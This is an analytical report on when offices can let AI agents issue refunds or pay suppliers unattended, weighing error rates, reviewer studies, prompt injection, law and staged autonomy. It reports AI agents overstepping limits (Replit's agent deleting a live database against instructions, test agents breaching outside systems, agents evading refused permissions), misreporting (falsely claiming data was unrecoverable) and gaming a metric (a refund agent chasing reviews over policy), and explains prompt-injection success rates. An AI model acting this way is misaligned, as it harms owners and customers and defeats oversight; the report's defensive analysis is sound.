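Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, can phone a business to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. Shortly after offering this feature to the public, Meta told employees in internal posts that Muse could now pass a call to a trained person, and turned on this option for half of them. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers had brought the success rate to 95–98% in some tests, compared with a "lower percentage" for the AI (Reuters, *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, The Business Times).

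She gave no figure for the AI, so nobody outside Meta can tell how large the gap between the AI and people was. According to the reported range, people also failed on 2% to 5% of the calls. An agent that succeeded on 94% might be good enough, since a user loses only a few minutes on a failed call to a hairdresser if Muse reports the failure. The user would lose more if Muse reported a booking it had never made.

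Part of the gap arose because some people wouldn't talk to an AI. One employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard one. An online booking form would solve that problem, but a better model wouldn't. An agent that processes refunds inside a company's own systems doesn't need strangers to talk to it.

Using people to make the calls also caused problems. Employees worried that call-centre contractors would see private information, and one found a racist reference by a contractor in a transcript. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that one tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have told users first and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. A company spokesperson said employees' reactions had been overwhelmingly positive.

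Google had used human callers in the same way years earlier for Duplex, its booking system. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, about a quarter of Duplex calls in 2019 began with a person, and 15% of the calls that the AI began needed a person to step in. The AI therefore completed about 64% of calls by itself (0.75 × 0.85). Duplex predates today's language models, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but it is more than Meta has disclosed.

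These cases make reports of autonomous work in general harder to trust. A customer who gets a haircut appointment can't tell whether an agent or a contractor arranged it. Meta tested an assistant called M a decade ago, and media reports later estimated that people had carried out about 70% of its tasks. Perplexity, an AI search company, acknowledged that people helped its shopping agent but didn't say how often.

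### When agents went wrong

In the incident closest to the work of an accounts office, IBM found a company's customer-service agent approving refunds outside policy, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV. Because these refunds earned good reviews, the agent began to pursue reviews instead of following the policy. Nobody has published how much money the company lost. It had no limit that the agent couldn't override, such as a program that compared each refund with the order date and price before releasing the money.

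A company that judged its agent by customer satisfaction would have missed this failure, because the scores would have improved as the errors increased. The failure also shows why an error rate measured once may not last. If an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a week started wrongly approving one in 20, at $60 each, the company would lose $3,000 a week. A clerk who checked 50 refunds at random in the first week, and missed 30% of the errors among them, would still have an 83% chance of finding at least one.

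The same report describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels. The system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. A cap on extra orders would have stopped the overproduction much sooner. Every surplus can came from the same mistake, so this is a real example of errors that occur together.

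In July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it, so the lasting harm was mostly his lost time and the damage to Replit's reputation. The agent had access to the live database while it was working on the program, and a written instruction was the only safeguard. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep test and live databases separate.

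In 2026 the developers of the leading models had failures of this kind themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations that had no part in the tests. The tests weren't reliably isolated, so the agents could reach real computers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks as a result. The incidents show that even expert developers can be wrong about what an agent can reach, but they aren't evidence that a refund agent is likely to attack anyone, because the developers had given these agents hacking tasks.

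In all of these cases except perhaps the drinks maker's, the agent had the technical means to do something its owner didn't want. More accurate agents would fail this way less often. But ordinary software controls would have prevented these failures, and the companies could have added them without waiting for a better model.

### Why successes and incidents don't give an error rate

Companies choose which results to publish. Klarna reported how many tasks its assistant handled and how much time it saved, figures that appeal to investors. A company whose refund agent failed in a pilot has little reason to announce it. Pan and colleagues looked for agents that had reached real users, so they couldn't measure how many others had failed before then.

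Incident reports have the opposite bias, and they also omit how much work the agents did in total. One database deleted by Replit's agent would be much more alarming if the agent had worked on a thousand live databases than if it had worked on ten million. The reports also overrepresent serious errors like deleted databases, because small ones, such as a refund that is $12 too high, don't make the news. Anthropic's sample does have a known total, and about 8,000 of its actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. But Anthropic classified the actions by risk and autonomy, not by whether they were correct.

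Companies also tend to give agents their easiest work first, so early results can be a misleading guide to the rest. Suppose an agent handles the easiest two thirds of a company's refund requests and gets 2% wrong. If it would get 20% of the remaining third wrong, giving it all the requests would raise its overall error rate to 8%, just above the 7% limit for $60 refunds. The company would go from a clear success to a small loss even though the agent hadn't changed. Its clerks would also look slower and less accurate after the first handover than before, because they would have only the hard cases left.

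That bias matters less to an office that intends to automate only the easy cases. Klarna's experience is encouraging for such an office because it suggests that a company can leave two thirds of its customer chats to AI for more than a year and choose to expand the system. A company would probably not do that if errors were causing large and obvious losses, but it could still have missed less obvious losses or losses that fell on customers.

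### Whether any routine task runs unattended with a known error rate

No company appears to have published an error rate for an agent that does a routine office task unattended and at scale. Klarna's agent works that way, but the company reports customer satisfaction instead of errors. Google reported how often people intervened in Duplex's work, but those people were standing by to help, and the figure leaves out any wrong bookings that nobody noticed. The *MADP* document pipeline has a published accuracy, but people review some of the documents.

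The missing error rates would not be hard to measure. If Klarna had staff grade a random 300 of its 1.3 million monthly errands and they found errors in 5%, the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 8%. At $3 a review, this would cost $900 a month. That sample would be far too small for supplier payments, but large enough to show whether an agent is anywhere near the standard for mistakes that cost little. Klarna and other companies may well have these figures already. Until one of them publishes them, an office that wants to know how often an agent gets refunds wrong will have to grade its own sample.

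## What would have to change before people can step back

Even if an agent's error rate is below break-even, an office may still be unable to leave it unattended. Other conditions have to be met, and a higher success rate doesn't guarantee any of them. The office would need a way to notice errors without reading every result, and the agent would have to resist strangers' instructions and keep to its own work. The law would have to allow unattended decisions. The office would also need procedures clear enough for an agent to follow, and systems that let staff undo the agent's mistakes.

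### Checking without reading everything

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. People who keep receiving approval requests stop reading them closely, a problem they call "approval fatigue". Their paper has no experiment of its own, but several teams measured in 2026 how much reviewers catch.

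Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In the main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some supplier invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the full invoices. The recipient and the file name look normal, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

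| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

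The share of errors caught, *d* in the break-even formula, rose from 45% to 76%, but each review took twice as long. Most of the gain came from showing reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they saw far more unsafe requests than a clerk would.

People also approve actions that nobody asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions itself and referred the rest to the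 participants. It referred all seven to them, and they still approved 46%.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but 81% of the rules they chose were "ask me", which put off the decision. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Yan also didn't assign everyone in the third group at random.

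Reviewers are poor judges of their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the visible tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. An office could therefore learn more from how long its reviewers take than from how sure they feel. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

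A clearer display can make people more overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so accuracy rose only because they rejected fewer correct answers. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the clearer display and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

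These sessions were short, so they can't show how a clerk performs in her third month of approving refunds. Other evidence suggests that she would do worse, because errors are rarer in an office. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. In one of its studies, they missed over half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

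Adding reviewers doesn't help much if the majority decides. If three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 57%. If the office stops every item that any one of them flags, it misses only 17% but has more false alarms.

More accurate agents could be harder to supervise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument, citing an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. People may also check less carefully after the AI gets a task right. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so its exact size is unreliable.

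Habit also weakens review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often, and fatigue may be part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies weak user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking.

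What people believe about an agent can also change how well they check its work, though the best-known experiment gives only limited support for this. Researchers from Boston University and BCG gave managers in finance and human resources five documents containing errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, some that a human employee called Alex had, and some that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the label made no significant difference across the 813 managers. Review was 16% weaker under the Alex-3 label only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts.

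In the accompanying survey, 23% of managers worked at such a company. If the share was the same in the experiment, the finding rests on about 190 people divided among three labels. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, and BCG's summary doesn't mention that the result applies only to this subgroup. The result is a reason not to give an agent a job title, but it is weak evidence about managers in general.

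Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers suggests that misplaced trust can create more work than it saves. By his calculation, underestimating the drafter's error rate tenfold saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of work later.

An office loses less by dropping weak review than by dropping good review, but weak review doesn't make the agent safe. Suppose clerks catch only 39% of errors, and the agent sends 1% of its $5,000 supplier payments to the wrong account. Without review, the office would lose $50,000 over 1,000 payments. Review costs $3,000 and prevents $19,500 of those losses, so the office should keep it. The agent is still unsafe with this review, because the office would lose the other $30,500.

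A better system would give people less to read. A program can check every payment against the list of approved bank accounts, since that takes no judgment, and clerks can grade a random sample to estimate the agent's error rate. Under Lijo's rule for dropping review, the refunds need only about 42 error-free audits, compared with 3,500 for the supplier payments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors among the agent's results. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. Lijo cautions that planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, so the catch rate for natural errors may be lower.

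The office has met this condition when the sampled error rate stays below break-even and the catch rate doesn't fall as volume grows. It should also track how much work people still have to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An office can start measuring all of this without waiting for a new model. How fast it progresses depends on whether managers will pay for grading that may show unwelcome results.

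### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its task. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a supplier's email as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An agent that handles invoices is constantly exposed to this risk because its work involves reading messages from outsiders.

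How often attacks succeed depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets were much harder to attack than others. With extra safeguards for web browsing, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for the same model, which it still called a meaningful risk. Newer models may resist attacks better, but an office should look for results from tests that allow repeated attempts.

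These rates can't go into the break-even formula like ordinary error rates, because fraud becomes more common when there is more money to gain, while an agent's misreadings don't. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and gains $5,000, each attempt is worth $50 to the thief on average. If an attempt costs ten cents, the success rate would have to fall below one in 50,000 before the attack became unprofitable.

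An office can achieve more by limiting what a thief could gain. If a program releases money only to bank accounts that staff have already verified, a hijacked agent can't send it to a new one. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, a false refund is worth at most the price of the order. Meta's Rule of Two applies the same logic by restricting which powers an agent may combine. None of this stops an injected instruction from making the agent disclose a customer's records, so the office also has to limit what the agent can read and whom it can write to.

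Having a person approve each action is a poor substitute. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to build a forbidden file, but the request the reviewer sees looks harmless.

Before people step back, skilled attackers with many attempts should be unable to make the agent do anything harmful in a copy of the office's own system. How soon that happens depends partly on model developers, and attackers adapt to each improvement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection. Offices should therefore plan for agents that outsiders can sometimes divert.

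### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. Suppose it can't find a purchase order in the folder its owner shared with it, so it uses a password from an old email to search the payroll system. It might then match the invoice correctly, and a test of success rates would count the task as a pass.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The case shows that a leading developer hadn't solved this problem in its newest model but could detect it before release. It doesn't show how often agents would exceed their scope in office work, where they usually have fewer tools and less reason to work around an obstacle.

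Users can find it hard to tell whether an agent is respecting a limit. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

Using a second language model to enforce the limits is only a partial solution. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and applies the user's rules. When Yan simulated rules that forbade a type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate may be lower in an ordinary office, but he doesn't consider the program reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

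Ordinary access controls are much firmer. If an agent's account can't open the payroll system and the agent can't reach any other passwords, it can't get in, however the model interprets its instructions. The harder cases are those where an agent needs a power it might misuse. An agent that issues refunds must be able to send money, and access rules can't limit refunds to the customers who deserve them.

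A firm could test whether an agent respects its limits by blocking the permitted way of doing a task and leaving a forbidden way open. If the agent stayed within its limits in all 3,000 runs of such a test, its violation rate would probably be below 0.1%. The firm would need to repeat the test with each new model. Developers determine how well models respect limits, but the firm decides which passwords and powers an agent gets.

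### Law, liability and insurance

A company can't expect to blame its agent for a mistake. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

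A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, so Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, goes too far in saying that the case established organizations' legal responsibility for what their agents output. But the airline's argument is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

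Liability makes errors more expensive for the firm, so the error rate has to be lower before it can stop reviewing. A wrongly refused refund in the earlier example cost the firm $60 and the customer $240. If one customer in four claims the $240 and wins, the firm's average loss doubles to $120 and its break-even error rate falls from about 7% to 3.6%.

Insurers are withdrawing from some AI risks while also selling new cover for them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the exclusions would make little difference to a firm whose agent issues a wrong refund. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that extends to professional liability, which covers some financial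 losses that a firm causes its clients. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A firm has to measure its agent's performance to buy such cover, so insurers could spread good measurement practices faster than regulators do.

Legal limits on automation apply more to decisions about people than to paperwork. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives individuals a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. European regulators' guidance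 requires human involvement to be meaningful, so a firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding an approver who never reads the cases.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring, managing workers and scoring people's credit. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to defer to the system, and override it. The Act doesn't generally require them to approve each action, so close monitoring with the power to intervene might be enough. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, both well before 2031. California's law of September 2026 addresses firing decisions made by AI alone, which are far from routine office work.

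| Task | How far these rules touch it |
|---|---|
| Matching invoices and paying companies | Hardly at all, since the decisions aren't about individuals |
| Issuing refunds to customers | Little for small sums; Article 22 might apply if refusing a large one seriously affects the customer |
| Answering customers' questions | Little, but the firm is likely to be liable for wrong answers |
| Scheduling staff | The AI Act applies if the system assigns work by people's behaviour or personal traits |
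| Deciding on a private customer's credit | Article 22 and the AI Act both apply |
| Dismissing an employee | Article 22, the AI Act and California's law can all apply |

The law therefore already allows full autonomy for most of an accounts office's work. The office is ready to hand over a task when it knows who would pay for an error and has insurance or enough money to cover a bad month. Legislators, courts and insurers determine how quickly people can step back, and they usually respond to losses that have already happened.

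### Written procedures and reversible actions

An agent can follow a returns policy only if the policy says what to do. Many offices rely on unwritten rules that only their clerks know, such as always giving a loyal customer an extra week. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed laid out the steps for their agents in advance, and better procedures accounted for much of the improvement in Anthropic's shop.

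An office can test its refund policy before it buys an agent by having two clerks separately decide the same 100 past refunds, using only the written policy. If they disagree on ten and each refund has one right answer, at least one clerk is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%, close to the 7% that the office can tolerate. An agent with the same instructions would probably have trouble with the same cases, and a better model wouldn't help if the policy lacks the rule needed to decide them.

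Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues call ways to undo an agent's actions "especially critical" when nobody approves the work beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and an office could use the same distinction to decide which actions need a prompt. But correcting a record doesn't always reverse the effects of a mistake. If an agent wrongly cancels an order, staff can reinstate it in a minute, but the supplier may already have sold the goods. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes measuring these unrecovered effects and their cost.

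Suppose an office holds each supplier payment for a day while a program compares it with the purchase order and the approved account, and the check catches 80% of wrong payments at negligible cost. The average loss from an agent's error then falls from $5,000 to $1,000. For a $3 review that catches 70% of errors, the break-even error rate rises from about 0.09% to 0.43%. If the MIT trend continues at its measured pace, agents would reach the break-even rate between about 2039 and 2042 instead of between 2044 and 2049.

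An office could test whether its systems are ready by processing a batch of deliberately wrong test payments and counting how much money it recovers. The pace of change depends on software budgets, banks, and old accounting systems that weren't built for reversals. Large companies often already have payment holds and approved supplier lists, but a small firm that pays bills from a banking app may have neither.

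### Which conditions are most likely to bind in 2031

A condition binds if it would keep a person approving the work even when the agent's error rate was low enough for that person to step back. The table ranks the five conditions from most to least likely to bind in 2031. The ranking is a judgment for an office that both issues refunds and pays suppliers.

| Condition | Why it may bind | Why it may not |
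|---|---|---|
| 1. Resistance to prompt injection | Attackers adapt, and no complete defence is in sight | Payment limits and approved accounts can make success worthless |
| 2. Procedures and reversibility | Old systems and unwritten rules don't improve when models do | Many large firms have the controls, and agents can help write procedures |
| 3. Checking without reading everything | Few managers measure their reviewers, and rare errors take thousands of audits to rule out | For refunds, a few dozen audits may be enough |
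| 4. Law and liability | EU rules on decisions about people should be in force | They leave invoices and most refunds alone |
| 5. Staying within scope | A leading developer still had trouble with it in 2026 | Ordinary access controls prevent most violations in a narrow job |

Prompt injection ranks first because it's the only one of the five where attackers gain from defeating each improvement. Procedures rank above checking because replacing an accounting system can take years, while an office can grade 42 refunds in an afternoon. Scope ranks last, assuming office agents keep narrow permissions. If firms instead give one general agent access to email, banking and personnel files, scope could move close to the top.

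The main reason to keep a person involved also depends on the task. If an agent can only refund the card a customer paid with, prompt injection matters much less, and the most likely reason to keep a clerk is that the returns policy has unwritten exceptions. For an agent that schedules staff, the main reason could be the law. Supplier payments to newly changed bank accounts are the hardest case, because the change usually arrives in a message from outside and a bank may be unable to recover the money. A clerk who approves the change based on the same message adds little protection. Calling a number already on file would add much more, and the office may still need someone to make that call in 2031.

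## Rules for how much autonomy to grant

An office with good controls still has to decide which tasks an agent may do alone, and on what evidence. Most of the advice from researchers, companies and regulators comes down to six rules:

1. Let the cost of an error, not the agent's ability, set the level of autonomy.
2. Free reversible actions first and keep approval for irreversible ones.
3. Relax approval only on demonstrated performance.
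4. Limit the length of tasks by the agent's horizon at the reliability needed, not by its 50% horizon.
5. Don't let an unsupervised agent combine untrusted input, sensitive access and outside action.
6. Let the agent decide when to ask only after measuring its discrimination.

### What the published guidance recommends

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles. Under the principle on human oversight, people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The firm that deploys the agent decides which level of autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it.

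The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital technology and media, advises firms to assess the risks of each use before deployment, limit what the agent can access, and introduce it gradually. It suggests human approval for high-stakes or unusual actions and for irreversible ones, such as payments. It also describes a looser arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval.

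Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy, because a person who reviews an assistant's work can catch its errors, but nobody reviews the work of an unattended agent. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". They suggest that firms set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must meet before it leaves its pilot.

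All three documents favour granting autonomy in stages, but none gives an error rate at which an office can let an agent issue refunds without approval. The two Singapore documents aren't independent of each other, because IMDA staff helped run the meeting behind the Consensus. The Princeton advice needs adjusting for tasks where errors are cheap. An agent that fails unpredictably on 5% of $60 refunds is within the break-even error rate of 7%, although one that fails unpredictably on 10% exceeds it.

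### Let the cost of an error set the level

This rule takes its premise from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability. IMDA lists factors that affect how serious an error would be, including whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and how much error the work can tolerate. It contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings.

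Break-even rates support the rule, since the same agent can be reliable enough to issue $60 refunds but far too unreliable to make $5,000 supplier payments. Ability still matters, because the cost of an error determines how low the error rate must be, and only the agent's record shows whether it is that low. An agent that gets 15% of $60 refunds wrong shouldn't issue them alone, even though each loss is small.

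An office can also misjudge the cost of an error by considering the usual one instead of the worst one the agent's permissions allow. If the agent normally refunds $60 but its account can send $50,000, one misread decimal point could be very expensive. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. A $100 limit in the payment software would prevent the agent from issuing larger refunds. The office should set such a limit before it chooses a level of autonomy, because the limit changes what an error can cost.

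IMDA also lists factors that make errors more likely, such as complex tasks and several agents working together. An office can use these to make a first guess at an agent's error rate. Once the office has measured that rate on its own work, the measured rate already reflects those factors, and counting them again would make the standard too strict.

### Free reversible actions first

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, describes in IMDA's framework how it applied this rule to its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request by how serious an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

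| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the requester's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Changes to the ledger's list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

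Dayos says the new system saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the company gives no error rate. The case shows that a company can run such a system, but not how well the agent does its work.

The reason for the rule is that an error does less harm if it can be undone. In the earlier example, a one-day hold on supplier payments cut the average loss from $5,000 to $1,000. But the rule can mislead, as the Dayos example shows. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person still knows whatever they read in the meantime.

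Reversal also depends on someone noticing the error in time. A clerk can correct a wrongly matched invoice until the payment run uses it. If the run is on Thursday and the audit is on Friday, the audit will catch the error too late for the clerk to correct it.

Conversely, some irreversible actions need no approval. IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible. Suppose a payment reminder with the wrong due date costs the office $5 in apologies. If a review costs $3 and catches 70% of errors, reviewing every reminder would waste money unless more than about 86% of them had errors. A reminder that reveals another customer's debts would cost much more, but the office could prevent that by giving the agent access to only one customer's record at a time.

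### Relax approval only on demonstrated performance

Bengio and colleagues want developers to use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, and Rabanser and colleagues compare the process to certifying an aircraft. An office that follows this advice has to know how long an agent must work without errors before it can act with less approval.

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong and the office checks *n* of them. If errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *e*)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *e*)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

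*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 3/*e*,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is about −*e*. After *n* checks without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

The refunds, with a break-even rate of about 7%, need 42 clean checks, and the supplier payments, with a rate of about 0.09%, need 3,500. At $3 a check, the refund trial costs $126 and the payment trial $10,500, in each case about as much as two uncaught errors. The payment trial is harder mainly because it takes eight months at 100 payments a week, while an office that issues 1,000 refunds a week can finish its trial in a morning.

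The table shows how the numbers change under less favourable assumptions.

| | $60 refunds | $5,000 supplier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Clean checks needed | 42 | 3,500 |
| Clean checks needed if the checker misses 30% of errors | 60 | 5,000 |
| Checks needed if the office allows one error | 67 | About 5,500 |
| Error rate at which an agent has a 90% chance of passing the basic test | 1 in 400 | 1 in 33,000 |

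The last row shows how strict the test is. An agent with a 1% error rate is easily good enough for the refunds, but it has only a 66% chance of getting 42 in a row right. An agent that barely meets the standard for payments will nearly always fail the test. An office can make these failures less common by checking more tasks and allowing an error or two, but that takes even longer.

The office also has to decide in advance how many refunds to check. If it restarts the count after every error and stops at the first 42 clean refunds in a row, a bad agent will eventually pass. One that gets 10% of refunds wrong would pass after about 825 refunds on average, which is less than a week's work.

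Even a properly planned trial can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. Forty-two refunds from one quiet morning may include none of the difficult ones. If one refund in 20 involves a gift card, even a random sample of 42 has a 12% chance of containing none. The office should draw its sample from several weeks and keep a separate count for each type of refund it can recognise, because a trial of only standard refunds provides no evidence about the others.

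A change to the model or process can also make the record obsolete. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model with its instructions, tools and working environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. Renewal could be quicker after a minor update. An accounts office can do without a certificate by repeating its own trial after each change. This is easy for refunds, but the model may be replaced before a payment trial ends.

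An agent can change even when nobody updates it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the firm approved it. They recommend monitoring the agent without relying on its own reports, and saving copies of its memory that staff can restore.

Finally, the 3/*n* bound fails when errors arrive together. Suppose the 3,500 payments went to 50 suppliers, 70 to each, and the agent tends to make the same mistake on every invoice from a given supplier. If the correlation between errors at the same supplier is ρ and the office checks *m* payments for each, a common approximation is that *n* payments provide as much information as

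*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,500 payments are worth about 443, and the upper bound rises from 0.09% to about 0.7%. For this reason, checking one invoice from each of 60 suppliers can reveal more than checking 60 invoices from the same supplier.

### Sample the work after release

Once an agent has passed its trial, a clerk can stop approving its refunds and grade a random sample instead. Suppose she grades 25 of each week's 1,000 requests, and the office returns to full approval whenever she finds two or more errors. If the agent's error rate stays at 1%, she will raise a false alarm about once every 39 weeks. If the rate rises to 15%, she has a 91% chance of raising the alarm in the first week.

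Sampling also lets her spend longer on each refund she checks. A check four times as long as the usual review costs $12, so 25 of them cost $300 a week. The usual review of all 1,000 refunds costs $3,000. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that slower checks find more.

She should draw the sample from all customer requests, including those the agent refused or never answered. If she checks only the refunds it issued, she will miss customers it wrongly turned away.

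The office still bears the losses from errors outside the sample. A week at a 15% error rate would cost about $9,000, compared with $600 at 1%. Checking five requests a day instead of all 25 on Friday would usually reveal the problem sooner. Bengio and colleagues also describe an Amazon Web Services design that automatically lowers an agent's autonomy when it detects a security incident. An accounts office could do the same after a failed sample.

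Sampling can't do this for the supplier payments, because a clerk who graded ten of the 100 payments each week would need nearly seven years to complete 3,500 checks. A program therefore has to check every payment against the purchase order and the approved account. The clerk's sample can only show whether the program is missing a common kind of error.

### Use the horizon at the reliability needed

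This rule follows from METR's warning that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. The horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Claude Opus 4.6 had a nominal 50% horizon of 12 hours. If the chance of failure per minute stays constant during a task, its horizon at the 93% success rate required for refunds is about 75 minutes. If that chance falls at the rate Hamilton found typical for AI models, the horizon is about 17 minutes. At the success rate required for supplier payments, the horizon is under a minute if the chance of failure stays constant and under a second if it falls at Hamilton's rate.

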